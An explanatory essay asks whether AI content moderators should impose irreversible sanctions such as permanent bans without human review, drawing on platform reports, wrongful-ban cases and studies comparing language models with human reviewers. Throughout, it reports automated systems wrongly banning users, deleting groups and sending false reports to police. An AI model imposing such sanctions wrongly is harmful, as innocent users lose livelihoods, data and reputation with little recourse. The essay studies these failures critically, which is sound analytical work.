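# Should AI moderators ever impose irreversible sanctions without human review?

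## What can an AI moderator do to a user?

Content moderation means enforcing an online platform's rules about what people may post and how they may behave. Companies such as Meta (which owns Facebook and Instagram), TikTok and YouTube use both software and paid reviewers to do this. An AI moderator is an automated system, increasingly a large language model (LLM), that decides whether a post or an account breaks the rules and may impose the penalty itself. These penalties, called sanctions, range from hiding a post to deleting an account.

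Human review on this scale is little like a hearing. Platforms outsource much of it to contractors in lower-wage countries. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes reviewers there who get through hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each.

### From upload to appeal

California law requires social media companies to describe their moderation to the state's attorney general, and TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026) explains what happens to a newly uploaded video. Before anyone can watch it, software checks the images, sound, title and description. If the software finds nothing, the video goes live. If it finds a possible violation with high confidence, it removes the video automatically. TikTok uses automatic removal for the most clear-cut violations, such as those involving nudity or youth safety. If the software's confidence is lower, the video goes to a human moderator,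 who rejects it or lets it through. Until the moderator decides, nobody can see the video, but the user hasn't lost it. This is a hold, a temporary freeze that stops possible harm while a decision is pending.

A video that passes the first check can be checked again if users report it. The system may also send it to a moderator if it becomes popular, because so many people are watching it.

When TikTok removes content, it notifies the user, gives a reason and offers an appeal to human moderators. In the European Union, such notices also go into a public database. One from 18 May 2026, TikTok's *Statement of reason details* (2026), lists the sanction (removal of content), the rule (harassment and bullying) and the origin of the case (TikTok's own investigation), then explains the rule in general terms.

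Most removals on TikTok are automatic. The company removed 184 million videos worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, about 0.5% of everything uploaded, and automated systems detected and took down 178 million of them (IT-Online, 2026). In the European Union, software handled 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025 (Social Media Today, 2026). The main attraction of automation is speed, and in 2024 more than 96% of the content that TikTok removed automatically came down before anyone had viewed it. This protects people who would have seen the content, but it also means that only the uploader was in a position to notice a mistaken removal.

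### How the software decides

Three kinds of system do the checking, and they go wrong in different ways.

The simplest method is matching, in which a program computes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each upload and checks it against a list of material that people have already judged. For child sexual abuse images, TikTok uses lists from the Internet Watch Foundation and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of such material, and matching tools from Microsoft and YouTube. Looser versions of matching find altered copies of a banned video or sound clip. Matching cannot recognise new material, and it takes no account of why someone posted a file, so a news report and a propaganda channel that use the same extremist clip produce the same match. If an innocent file is listed by mistake, everyone who shares it risks being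 penalised.

A trained classifier can handle new material. Engineers train a model on thousands of examples that people have labelled as breaking a rule or not, and the model then gives each new post a score. The company sets one score above which the system removes a post and a lower one above which it sends the post to a person for review. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, says such models may catch a particular insult but miss meaning that depends on context, such as sarcasm, cultural references or coded phrases. New slang requires new labelled examples, which take time to collect. The labels can also be unreliable. In one dataset the survey covers, made up mostly of statements that were toxic only by implication, the human annotators agreed only moderately about which ones were harmful.

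In the newest method, policy-as-prompt, the platform gives a language model the written rule and the post and asks whether the post breaks the rule. When the rule changes, staff edit the text instead of collecting thousands of new examples, and the model can return an explanation with its answer. Running a large model on every post is often too slow and expensive, so, as Kath and colleagues explain, platforms typically use small, fast models for most posts and the LLM for borderline ones. The LLM therefore handles the cases where mistakes are most likely.

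Sources disagree about how well LLMs handle sarcasm and other indirect language. Kath and colleagues say LLMs can handle sarcasm and cultural nuance, which older models cannot. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, says in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) that LLMs still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, as well as with bias and invented facts. Both can be right, if LLMs are better at irony than classifiers were but still not good at it. Models can also flag too much or too little. The Google survey describes a 2025 comparison in which some models trained to follow instructions let too much abuse through, while chat models tuned for caution, among them GPT-3.5, flagged too much. Those models are now several generations old, but a platform still has to measure whether its current model flags too much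 or too little.

Platforms combine these methods. Meta trained its moderation LLMs partly on human reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), so their decisions reflect past judgements as well as written policy. Platforms also assess how an account behaves, regardless of what it posts. TikTok says its automated systems blocked the creation of more than two billion spam accounts, far more than human reviewers could have checked by hand.

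### The range of sanctions

The table runs roughly from the mildest sanction to the gravest.

| Sanction | Effect on the user | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced visibility | The post stays up but fewer people come across it | TikTok keeps a video out of its For You feed, the main stream of recommendations |
| Removal | The post disappears | Standard on all large platforms |
| Strike | The account's record carries a mark that counts towards later penalties | Facebook and Instagram |
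| Feature limit | The user cannot, for a time, send direct messages or broadcast live | TikTok suspends messaging; Instagram blocks live video |
| Suspension | The user cannot post or comment for a set period | Facebook, for one to 30 days |
| Permanent ban | The account closes with no end date | Meta calls this account disablement |
| Deletion of a space | A group, page, server or forum closes for everyone in it | Facebook groups and pages |
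| Report to the authorities | Information about the user goes to NCMEC or the police | Suspected child abuse, imminent threats to life |

Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent NCMEC more than two million reports of child sexual exploitation in the third quarter of 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

Sanctions become more severe as a user accumulates strikes. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first strike on Facebook usually brings only a warning. Two to six strikes block the user from particular features for a while, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the user from creating any content for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and later ones for 30. If Meta accepts that it made a mistake, it restores the post and cancels the strike. Meta's *Counting strikes* explains that strikes expire after a year and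 that, for most violations, Meta does not count posts more than 90 days old.

Instagram also counts strikes but lacks most of these steps. Meta told the Oversight Board that it does not suspend Instagram accounts for breaking the rules and only stops them from broadcasting live. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), its first decision on a permanent ban, the Board pointed out that only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and that many of them never do. An ordinary Instagram user may therefore face no serious penalty between a warning and losing the account. The Board also found that Meta's public explanations contradict each other, since one page puts the first 30-day restriction after five strikes and another puts it after ten.

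### Two routes to a permanent ban

Meta disables accounts "at scale" once they reach a certain number of strikes, or a separate number of severe strikes. The Oversight Board describes this threshold as automatic. Each strike may also have come from an automated removal, so an automated system can ban a user based on its own earlier decisions. The user may not have bothered to contest some of them because a warning had no immediate consequences.

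The other route is a single grave violation, which the Board calls "one and done". Meta's standard example is child sexual exploitation, but credible threats of deadly violence, trade in high-risk drugs and human exploitation also qualify. In the Board's case, an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had twice shown a bullseye over a journalist's face. The account had nearly reached the strike threshold when Meta's staff banned it for the threats. They examined the threats only because the journalist knew people at the company and complained to them directly. The Board upheld the ban but criticised the delay, which had left her exposed. Missed violations also harm people, and a faster automated system might have served her better than Meta's staff did.

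Under Meta's *Disabling accounts*, a user can lose an account without posting anything. The company may disable it based on signals such as liking or saving violating content, or belonging to a group that Meta has removed for a severe violation.

### Errors and reviews

Suppose users publish 10,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules, and an AI moderator removes 90 posts. Of the removed posts, 81 broke the rules and nine did not. The nine are wrongful sanctions, or false positives. The 19 rule-breaking posts that stay up are missed violations. Precision is the share of sanctions that were correct, which here is 81 out of 90, or 90%.

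Meta reports its moderation errors in two ways. For the third quarter of 2025, it put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram, which means that about one removal in ten was wrong. It also reported that wrongful removals made up less than 0.1% of all content. Both statements are accurate, but precision is the figure that matters to someone who has just lost a post. These figures cover pieces of content, so they do not show how often a permanent ban is wrong.

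Human review can happen before a sanction takes effect (prior review) or after it (later review). With prior review, a careful reviewer in the example would spare the nine innocent posts, but the other 81 would stay up until they were reviewed, unless the platform placed a hold on them. With later review, which usually follows a user's appeal, all 90 posts come down immediately, and the nine innocent users have to understand the notice and complain. Neither kind of review catches the 19 missed violations, because the system never flagged them.

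### The move to AI-first enforcement

Meta announced in March, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. Each system would be deployed only after it had consistently outperformed the existing methods. The systems are to take over repetitive reviews of graphic material and areas where offenders keep changing their tactics, such as drug sales and scams. People will still write the rules, train and test the models, and make the decisions with the highest stakes. Meta's two examples of such decisions are the final decision on appeals against a permanent ban and informing the police when the law requires it. The ban itself is not among the examples, so the plan as written provides for later human review if the user appeals but leaves room for an AI system to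 impose the ban alone.

*Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a June Financial Times report that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload for certain types of content by the end of 2026. LLMs had by then replaced half of all requests for human review, according to heise online's account of the same report. Some employees complained that the rollout was too quick and that the models had blocked harmless posts. Meta rejects the criticism and says the new systems make fewer mistakes than people do.

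YouTube's Content ID compares uploads with files that copyright holders supply, and can block a video with no person involved. Volunteers do much of the daily moderation on Reddit and Discord, where they run their own communities and bots. Reddit's AutoModerator follows rules that each community's moderators write, such as removing posts that contain certain words or come from very new accounts. Discord's AutoMod can block a message before it appears and temporarily silence the sender.

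A volunteer's bot can at worst ban a user from one community. The company that runs the platform can close the user's account everywhere on it and can also delete the community. Under Meta's rules on strikes, when the manager of a Facebook group approves a post that breaks the rules, Meta may count a strike against the group, and one serious violation can be enough to delete it. Membership of a deleted group can also count against a user's account, so deleting a group may penalize people who never posted in it.

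Camille Hanson exhausted Meta's appeals process in the spring of 2026. She and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal and had nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram when Meta flagged their accounts for deletion for fraud and deception. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her that she could not request another review, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI is deleting accounts* (2026). The article describes the appeal as automated, though Meta's stated policy is that people make the final decision on such appeals. Meta replied that its older tools, not its new models, had banned the accounts in the press reports.

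A verdict is final when the user can't appeal it any further within the company. A removal that nobody appeals is just as final, and platforms already settle many posts that way. The question is which sanctions, if any, an AI moderator should be allowed to make final before a person has reviewed the case.

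## When is a sanction irreversible?

Camille Hanson got her account back. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* points out that when Meta refused her appeal, it wrote that all her information would be permanently deleted, and it never told her which post had broken the rules. Her husband said it was like someone shutting your storefront overnight. Then the New York Times asked Meta about five banned accounts, including the Hansons'. After a second review, Meta decided that it had banned two by mistake, two because of hacking and one for good reason, according to King of Computer Media's *Not Just Taiwan* (2026), which retells the newspaper's report. Meta wrote to Hanson that her activity complied with its fraud rules, apologized and said she could use Instagram again. The newspaper published its report on 21 July, about four months after the first notice.

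People call a sanction irreversible for three reasons. It is technically irreversible if the data is gone and nobody can restore the account. It is procedurally final if the user has run out of appeals. It is irreversible in effect if the account comes back but the loss remains. Hanson's ban was procedurally final under Meta's own rules, though a newspaper got it overturned by asking questions. It wasn't technically irreversible, since Meta could still restore the account. It was irreversible in effect to the extent that the couple lost students and income in the meantime.

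Irreversibility should be defined by a sanction's effect, since that matters most to the user. A sanction is irreversible if nobody can make good its main losses afterwards, even if the platform admits the mistake. The definition is limited to main losses because every sanction takes something that can't be returned, even if it is only an afternoon spent on an appeal. Which losses are the main ones depends on what the account was for. Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, lists livelihoods, contact with friends and family, and whole libraries of photos in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*. Dawson reports in *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* (2026) that the artist Emma Shapiro, who began her case in July, is claiming for her archive, her audience and her professional visibility. Meta could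 restore an archive quickly if it still has the files, but an audience that has drifted away is harder to restore.

### Permanent bans that end and temporary ones that don't

YouTube's channel terminations have no end date, but a successful appeal restores the original channel with its videos and subscribers, Search Engine Journal reports. In a pilot programme, YouTube also lets some creators request a new channel one year after termination, even if their appeal failed, though not those it removed for copyright infringement. The new channel lets the creator back onto YouTube but doesn't restore the old audience.

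A ban that the platform lifts after six months may be reversible or irreversible, depending on how the account was used. Someone who used it to keep up with friends gets back the photos, contacts and old conversations. They have missed half a year of new ones, but most of the account's value has survived. A shop that found its customers there may have closed by then. Money can't make up for a missed date, but it could in principle repair some of the shop's losses, so a platform that compensated businesses for wrongful bans would impose fewer irreversible sanctions.

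On 17 October 2026 the No Kings movement held thousands of protests against President Trump across the United States, focused on getting people to vote early in the midterm elections. At about 1.30 pm Eastern time, its Instagram account went offline. The account came back some 90 minutes later, but the organisers could not post until after five, as Legum reports in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (2026). The sanction was short, and Meta apologised the same evening, but the movement had lost its main channel at the height of the protests, and the apology could not reverse that loss.

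Meta first said that accounts which post, share or comment very often can trigger its automated systems. No Kings replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. A Meta spokesperson then said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, at about four times the earlier volume. In both explanations, a surge of activity triggered the sanction, and accounts are busiest when something important is happening. Such a rule may do little harm on average over a year but still tend to sanction accounts on the days when an interruption does the most damage.

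A seven-day suspension in election week is irreversible for a candidate or a local newspaper, though the same suspension in a quiet month would do little harm. Even hiding a post is irreversible if the post tells people where to find shelter that night. During a run-off election, a Brazilian court ordered Meta to stop limiting President Lula's accounts. According to Legum, Meta acknowledged the restrictions and blamed technical glitches. Reduced visibility is also hard to notice, so a user may not complain until the vote is over.

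### How long a user has

Platforms often wait between disabling an account and erasing it. Deletion can begin if the user's appeal fails or the deadline to appeal passes, and backup copies then expire on a separate schedule. Discord, for example, keeps database backups for 30 to 45 days.

Facebook usually gives users 180 days to appeal, according to the consumer-technology writer Kurt Knutsson, but if it refuses the appeal, that decision is final, even if it comes early in that period. A reader of AARP, the American organisation for older people, received a refusal within minutes. The table's 90-day figure comes from Meta's terms, as the website ConductAtlas records them. The other rows come from YouTube's *Channel or account terminations* and Google's *Your account is disabled*.

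| Service | Time to appeal | What happens to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Usually 180 days, varying by region; no further review after a refusal | Erasure can take up to 90 days once deletion begins |
| YouTube channel | One year, with a limit on the number of appeals | The creator can't download the videos but can download other Google data |
| Google Account | No general deadline given; for some violations, two appeals at most | After a failed appeal, Google considers the account for deletion; it may refuse a download after bans for child abuse or terrorist content |

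Meta says erasure takes up to 90 days, but it doesn't promise in that statement to keep a copy for any minimum period. A user whose appeal has failed therefore can't tell how long Meta could still correct a mistake.

In January 2026, Google set a 180-day limit on appeals of account terminations for developers on its Play app store. *Account termination appeal time limit* explains that nearly all successful appeals are resolved within six months. That is a reasonable basis for a deadline if the user already has all the evidence, but sometimes evidence arrives later. In a comment published by the Oversight Board, a woman describes losing an Instagram account she had held for more than 15 years over copyright complaints. She says the complainant withdrew them, but Meta kept the account closed. Another user reports that Meta admitted a false finding of child exploitation on Facebook and restored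 that account, but left the linked Instagram account disabled and offered no way to appeal. These are the users' own versions. If they are right, Meta could have corrected both mistakes but had no procedure for doing so.

### When the data is gone

In 2026 another woman lost Facebook and Instagram accounts that held 20 years of photographs, posts and contacts. Meta did not tell her which rules she had broken and closed her appeal within minutes, according to InternetUA's *Meta заблокувала жінці Facebook та Instagram із 20 роками цифрових спогадів* (2026). She compared the loss to a fire (TechRadar, *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman's 'digital memories'*). Unless Meta reopens the case, the loss is the same to her whether or not the files still exist. Once Meta erases them, it could return only an empty account, even if it fully admitted its error. Letting users download their files before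 deletion would prevent the worst of this, but some of the users who wrote to the Oversight Board complained that they could not do so.

In the best-known case of this kind, a father in San Francisco photographed his son's swollen genitals in February 2021 because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times, who calls him Mark, reported the case in *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022). Mark's phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as child sexual abuse material. Google's procedure required a person to confirm such flags, so human review evidently failed too. Two days after he took the pictures, Google disabled his account. He lost his email, contacts, family photos and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number.

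Google reported Mark, and the police obtained the contents of his account. They concluded that no crime had occurred, but the investigator could not reach him because his phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned the outcome in December, ten months after the ban. He sent Google the police report, but Google refused to restore the account. When Hill wrote, Google was going to delete his files, and he was trying to get the copy that the police had on a memory stick.

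Google's current rules might not help him. Users can give a Google reviewer new information in a second appeal, but Google closes any appeals after that. A user who had used both in the first weeks could do nothing with a police letter that arrived in December. Google can also still refuse to let users download their data after banning them for child abuse content.

A false report to the police is irreversible almost from the moment the platform sends it. The platform can tell the police that it was wrong, but by then strangers may have read the user's messages and looked through the family's photos. The accusation does damage even without an investigation. Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years. The Next Web reports that Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized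 them, and that her identity documents and complaints had no effect until the New York Times stepped in. Charles Fossett-Lee, who owns a children's gymnastics business in Santa Barbara, told the broadcaster ABC7 that Meta had taken down its pages and his personal account. TechRound describes him as one of several people who say they were caught by mistake in a Meta drive against predatory accounts. A children's gym may not survive that suspicion, and restoring its page does not reassure parents who have already heard the rumour.

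### When other people bear the loss

Some removals destroy material that matters more to others than to the person who posted it. In 2017, the International Criminal Court relied on social media videos when it issued a warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of 33 killings. In *"Video Unavailable"* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts cited in its own reports and found that 619 of 5,396, or 11%, had disappeared. Some uploaders may have deleted their own posts, so the figure does not measure wrongful removals, but it shows how quickly such evidence can disappear from public view, even after a human rights organisation has recognised its value.

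In 2023 the BBC tested Instagram and YouTube by uploading footage of attacks on civilians in Ukraine. Instagram removed three of the four videos within a minute. YouTube removed the same three soon afterwards and rejected an appeal that described them as evidence of war crimes. That year the Oversight Board urged Meta to develop a protocol for preserving evidence of atrocities and sharing it with the authorities. Appeals are a weak safeguard for such footage because the person who filmed an attack may be dead or in hiding, and prosecutors and the victims' families may not know that the video existed.

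The members of a deleted group are in a similar position. In June 2025 Meta suspended Facebook groups around the world. TechCrunch reported that a bird photography group with nearly a million members had received a notice about nudity, and that a Pokémon group had been accused of referring to dangerous organisations. *Meta's AI Moderation Error Causes Mass Facebook Group and Account Bans Worldwide* (OECD, 2025) attributes the suspensions to a malfunction in Meta's AI moderation. According to TechRound, Meta admitted that it had wrongly removed groups but denied any wider problem. Some administrators advised others to wait a few days for Meta to fix the error rather than appeal.

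If Meta restores a group within days, the damage is small. After six months, Meta can still restore the posts and the membership list, but the members may have found another place or stopped talking to each other. People in a support group often know one another only through the group, so they have no other way to regroup. Nobody has accused the ordinary members of anything, so they have no decision of their own to appeal.

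Under Meta's *Account Integrity*, the company may disable groups and pages that have broken no rule themselves because their owner also owns a disabled account. One wrongful ban can therefore close a group that thousands of people use. By the definition above, deleting a large, active group is usually irreversible for its members, even when the ban is reversible for its owner.

### Harm from doing nothing

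Leaving a post up can be irreversible too. A threat, a fraud or a stolen intimate image does its damage while the platform is still deciding, and removing it a week later does not undo that damage. In the case of the threatened journalist, the Oversight Board cites a survey of women journalists in which more than 40% had suffered offline harm linked to attacks that began online, twice the share in 2020. The Board separately cites research in which 30% of the women journalists surveyed censored themselves. Someone who has sent their savings to a fraudster may never recover them, and the person in a stolen intimate image can't get rid of every copy.

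On this view, making an AI moderator wait for a person shifts some irreversible harm from wrongly accused users to other people, who never agreed to bear it and can't reverse it by appeal. A platform can restore an innocent post after a day, but it can't make viewers forget an image they have seen. This is a strong case for letting software act first, particularly on threats and intimate images.

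The need to protect victims quickly is a reason to hide material and, where necessary, freeze the account. It isn't a reason to erase data or close off appeals just as quickly, because neither step protects the victim further once the post is hidden and its author can't publish. A permanent ban may deter other people in a way that a freeze does not, but it doesn't have to be imposed within seconds to do so. An immediate hold would have stopped the threats against the journalist on Instagram as effectively as a ban. It would also have been enough against the Hansons if they had been defrauding people. Since they weren't, the harm to them would have depended on how long Meta took to find out.

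## Do language models make fewer mistakes than human moderators?

Meta says they do. In July 2026 its spokesman Daniel Roberts said that the company's new moderation tools made 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and caught 10% more violations, according to The Next Web. Meta repeated both figures in November in reply to a Guardian report in which employees complained that the AI systems missed nuance, particularly outside English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the reply, which describes the figures as averages from the latest tests. In March Meta had said that in early-stage testing on a narrower task, detecting adult sexual solicitation, its systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

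All of this may be true, but "13% fewer" doesn't show how many mistakes either the system or the human reviewers make. If reviewers wrongly sanction 1,000 users in a month, a 13% improvement leaves 870, and if they wrongly sanction 100,000, it leaves 87,000. The system could also do much better than reviewers on spam but worse on satire, and still make fewer mistakes on average. The result also depends on which people Meta used for the comparison, because a contractor with seconds for each item is easier to outperform than a specialist with time to look at the whole account.

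Meta publishes one absolute figure, for precision. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts this at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removed post in twelve had broken no rule. Meta reported just over 87% for Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, so precision there has improved. But the measure combines removals by people, older software and new models, so it can't show which of them caused the improvement.

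Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers relabel a sample of the content Meta has acted on. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement. This is a reasonable way to measure errors, but Meta is checking its own decisions, and the sample contains posts rather than banned accounts.

Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that the page of a Senate candidate in Florida was wrongly restricted, as were those of No Kings and President Lula. Three conspicuous errors among billions of decisions are compatible with almost any error rate, so news reports like this can't show how often automated moderation is wrong.

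### Why rare violations lead to wrongful bans

Suppose a platform runs an AI moderator over one million accounts, of which 5,000 (0.5%) break the rules. The system catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.5% of the innocent accounts. It therefore flags 4,750 violators and 4,975 of the 995,000 innocent accounts, so about 49% of its 9,725 flags are correct. If every flag automatically led to a permanent ban, slightly more than half of the banned users would be innocent.

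Three numbers determine the result: the share of accounts that break the rules (the base rate, *p*), the share of violators that the system catches (its recall, *r*) and the share of innocent accounts that it flags (its false positive rate, *f*).

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

If 5% of the accounts were violators, the same software would make 47,500 correct flags and 4,750 wrongful ones. Its precision would be 91%, about what Meta reports for posts. A platform therefore can't assume that a precision figure from one population holds in another, such as accounts facing a permanent ban. At the original base rate of 0.5%, a system that caught 95% of violators would reach 99% precision only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one innocent account in 21,000. Cutting the software's wrongful flags by 13% would raise its precision from 49% to 52%.

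The best reply to this example is that platforms mostly judge accounts with strikes or user reports, rather than accounts picked at random. Violators are more common among these accounts, so precision should be higher if the strikes were correct and the reports honest.

### Tests against trained reviewers

Professional reviewers did better than all six models tested in *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work for Zefr, a company that keeps advertisements away from unsuitable videos. They collected 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram and asked the models whether each belonged in a risk category, such as drugs or violent death. Zefr's reviewers had labelled the same videos, and a senior colleague checked a sample of their work.

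Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the two best models overall, found slightly more of the risky videos than the human reviewers did. But the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 23% of the other videos, compared with about 2% for the reviewers. The whole job cost $56 with Gemini and $974 with the reviewers.

The comparison is somewhat biased in the humans' favour, because a colleague on the same team decided what counted as correct. The models are also several generations old, and the test used an advertiser's preferences rather than a platform's rules. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, used newer models and the actual policy of Bluesky, a social network similar to X. Two of the researchers independently labelled 4,000 posts, and a third resolved their disagreements. The team then compared the models with Bluesky's own system,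 in which software labels sexual and graphic material and human moderators handle rudeness, intolerance and threats.

| Test | Moderator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos, 55% of them risky (Levi and colleagues) | Professional reviewers | 98% | 97% |
| | GPT-4o | 94% | 83% |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 98% |
| Random Bluesky posts, 2.7% of them unsafe (Majumdar and colleagues) | Bluesky's people and software | 100% | 12% |
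| | Gemini 3.5 | 55% | 67% |
| | GPT-5.6 | 31% | 58% |

The random sample contained 1,000 posts, of which 27 were unsafe. The rates in the table imply that Gemini 3.5 found about 18 of them and wrongly flagged about 15 harmless posts, while GPT-5.6 found about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35. Bluesky's system missed most of the unsafe posts. It wrongly flagged no harmless posts, but it labelled so few posts that this could easily be luck.

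Majumdar and colleagues conclude that the models substantially outperform Bluesky's system based on the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally. F1 is a sensible measure if the sanction is a warning label that the user can contest. But a wrongful flag does much more harm when the sanction is a permanent ban, which makes Gemini 3.5's 15 mistakes hard to accept.

Other results from the test favour the models more. None of them flagged any of 1,000 plainly innocent posts from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities. Bluesky's system looks worse on harder posts. In a sample of posts it had labelled, balanced across categories, the researchers judged that about one in six broke no rule. Among 1,000 posts that it had left unlabelled but that closely resembled labelled ones, 35% were unsafe, and the models found more than four-fifths of those.

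So a new model can easily beat an understaffed moderation system at finding violations. The Zefr test suggests that professional reviewers sanction fewer innocent people, at least compared with older models. Neither study measured permanent bans, which usually depend on an account's history as well as a single post.

Moderation gets much harder when violations are very rare, as the largest test shows. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) drew 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and had three trained native speakers label each one. Across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average. GPT-5.1 could catch a large share of them only by also flagging many more tweets that were not hateful. The researchers gave it a definition of hate speech with a few examples of what to look for, so a longer policy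 might have helped.

Older classifiers were no better at deciding which tweets to delete, but they were good at ranking tweets by how likely they were to be hateful. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. If Twitter had deleted that whole 3.2%, fewer than one in 20 of the deleted tweets would have been hateful. It would still have been a very useful list for human reviewers to check, and Tonneau and colleagues recommend using AI this way. Without such a list, people had not done well, since 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after they appeared.

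### Words that depend on the speaker

Many of the wrongly flagged tweets quoted or mentioned hate speech without endorsing it. People often do this to report abuse or argue against it, a practice that researchers call counter-speech. If someone posts a racist message they received to show what they put up with, a system that relies on the offensive words in it may punish the victim.

Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem, because members of a group may use with pride or affection a word that outsiders use as an insult. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models and four specialised moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. None of the systems reliably agreed with the community members' labels, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed.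 Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt changed the models' explanations more than their verdicts.

The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which a moderator often can't know. Part of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information rather than poor judgement, and a human reviewer with only the text might do badly too. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3, were also old. Still, a final sanction leaves the author no chance to explain that they belong to the group.

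Errors also vary by language. Tonneau and colleagues measured the average precision of the best conventional classifier in each language. This score summarises precision across all possible thresholds and has a maximum of 1. It was 0.31 in French, 0.28 in Spanish, 0.11 in English, 0.08 in Arabic and 0.02 in Turkish. The Zefr researchers found that their models did worse outside English. For example, all six classified a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content. Meta says its new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how often the systems are wrong in each language.

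The live-streaming site Twitch has a tool called AutoMod that filters viewers' chat messages. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) set up private streams and ran more than 107,000 comments from four research datasets through the tool. At its strictest setting, AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful comments. The researchers replaced the names of groups with slurs in 110 hateful comments it had missed, and it blocked all of them. Depending on the setting, it also blocked between 89.5% and 98.5% of harmless statements that used sensitive words to teach or encourage, which Twitch's guidelines allow.

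These results provide little evidence about permanent bans by language models, because AutoMod is an older kind of machine-learning filter that blocks single messages and that streamers can adjust. The test was also entirely in English, and its harmless statements were built around only 20 sensitive phrases. Language models that received Twitch's guidelines did better on the same kind of material. However, the audit shows that a company can deploy a filter that contradicts its written policy, and that outsiders may be the ones to document the contradiction.

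### The same mistake many times over

When one human reviewer gets a case wrong because they are tired or misread a joke, another might have decided it correctly, but software repeats the same mistakes. When Shukla and colleagues sent AutoMod 100 hateful comments, it blocked 35. It blocked the same 35 when they sent the comments again, mixed with 100 harmless ones.

A model's consistency is an advantage when its verdict is right, because users who do the same thing get the same treatment. But it also repeats a wrongful sanction for everyone who posts something similar until somebody notices. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) mentions a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025. Meta can restore posts after such a bug, but after a similar bug in a system that imposed final bans, the company would have to find the wrongly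 banned users itself.

Strike systems also protect users less than they seem to, because a model can repeat the same mistake. If 9% of strikes are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that two strikes on the same account are both wrong is less than 1%. But a model that misreads someone's dialect or sense of humour is likely to do so again, so many strikes on one account may all come from the same misunderstanding.

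Requiring different models to agree might reduce wrongful flags. *Moderating Harm* (2025) compared versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini with human reviewers on 5,080 YouTube comments. GPT tended to flag harmless talk about emotions and mental health, while Claude flagged sarcasm and exaggeration. All three wrongly flagged the same comment in only 12 cases. A platform that required all three to agree would therefore have avoided most of the wrongful flags, far more than if it had asked the same model twice, but it would also have missed violations that only one or two of them caught.

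### Changes in wording and in the model

A platform that uses policy-as-prompt has to decide how much of its policy to include. Majumdar and colleagues found that models flagged roughly half as many posts when given detailed rules and exceptions as when given a bare list of forbidden categories. Yet 95–96% of verdicts stayed the same whatever the level of detail, because most posts are harmless under any wording. The wording therefore matters mainly for the few posts at risk of a sanction. Facts about people can also change verdicts. Kath and colleagues describe an experiment with GPT-3.5 in which adding a user's psychological traits to the prompt reversed up to 9% of classifications when the traits clashed with the message.

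Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that no prompt can guarantee how a model will behave. A platform's rules are only one of several sets of instructions the model receives, and those of the company that developed it take priority. They also argue that a model can't take responsibility for a decision, which would remain true even if it never made a mistake. They conclude that models should only assist human decisions. This is a short position paper with no experiment, and the point about priority applies less to Meta, which can use its own model, than to a small forum that rents one.

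A platform may also change the model it uses. Heise online reports that Meta used Google's Gemini for moderation before telling employees to switch to its own Muse Spark. An error rate measured on Gemini is not evidence of Muse Spark's error rate.

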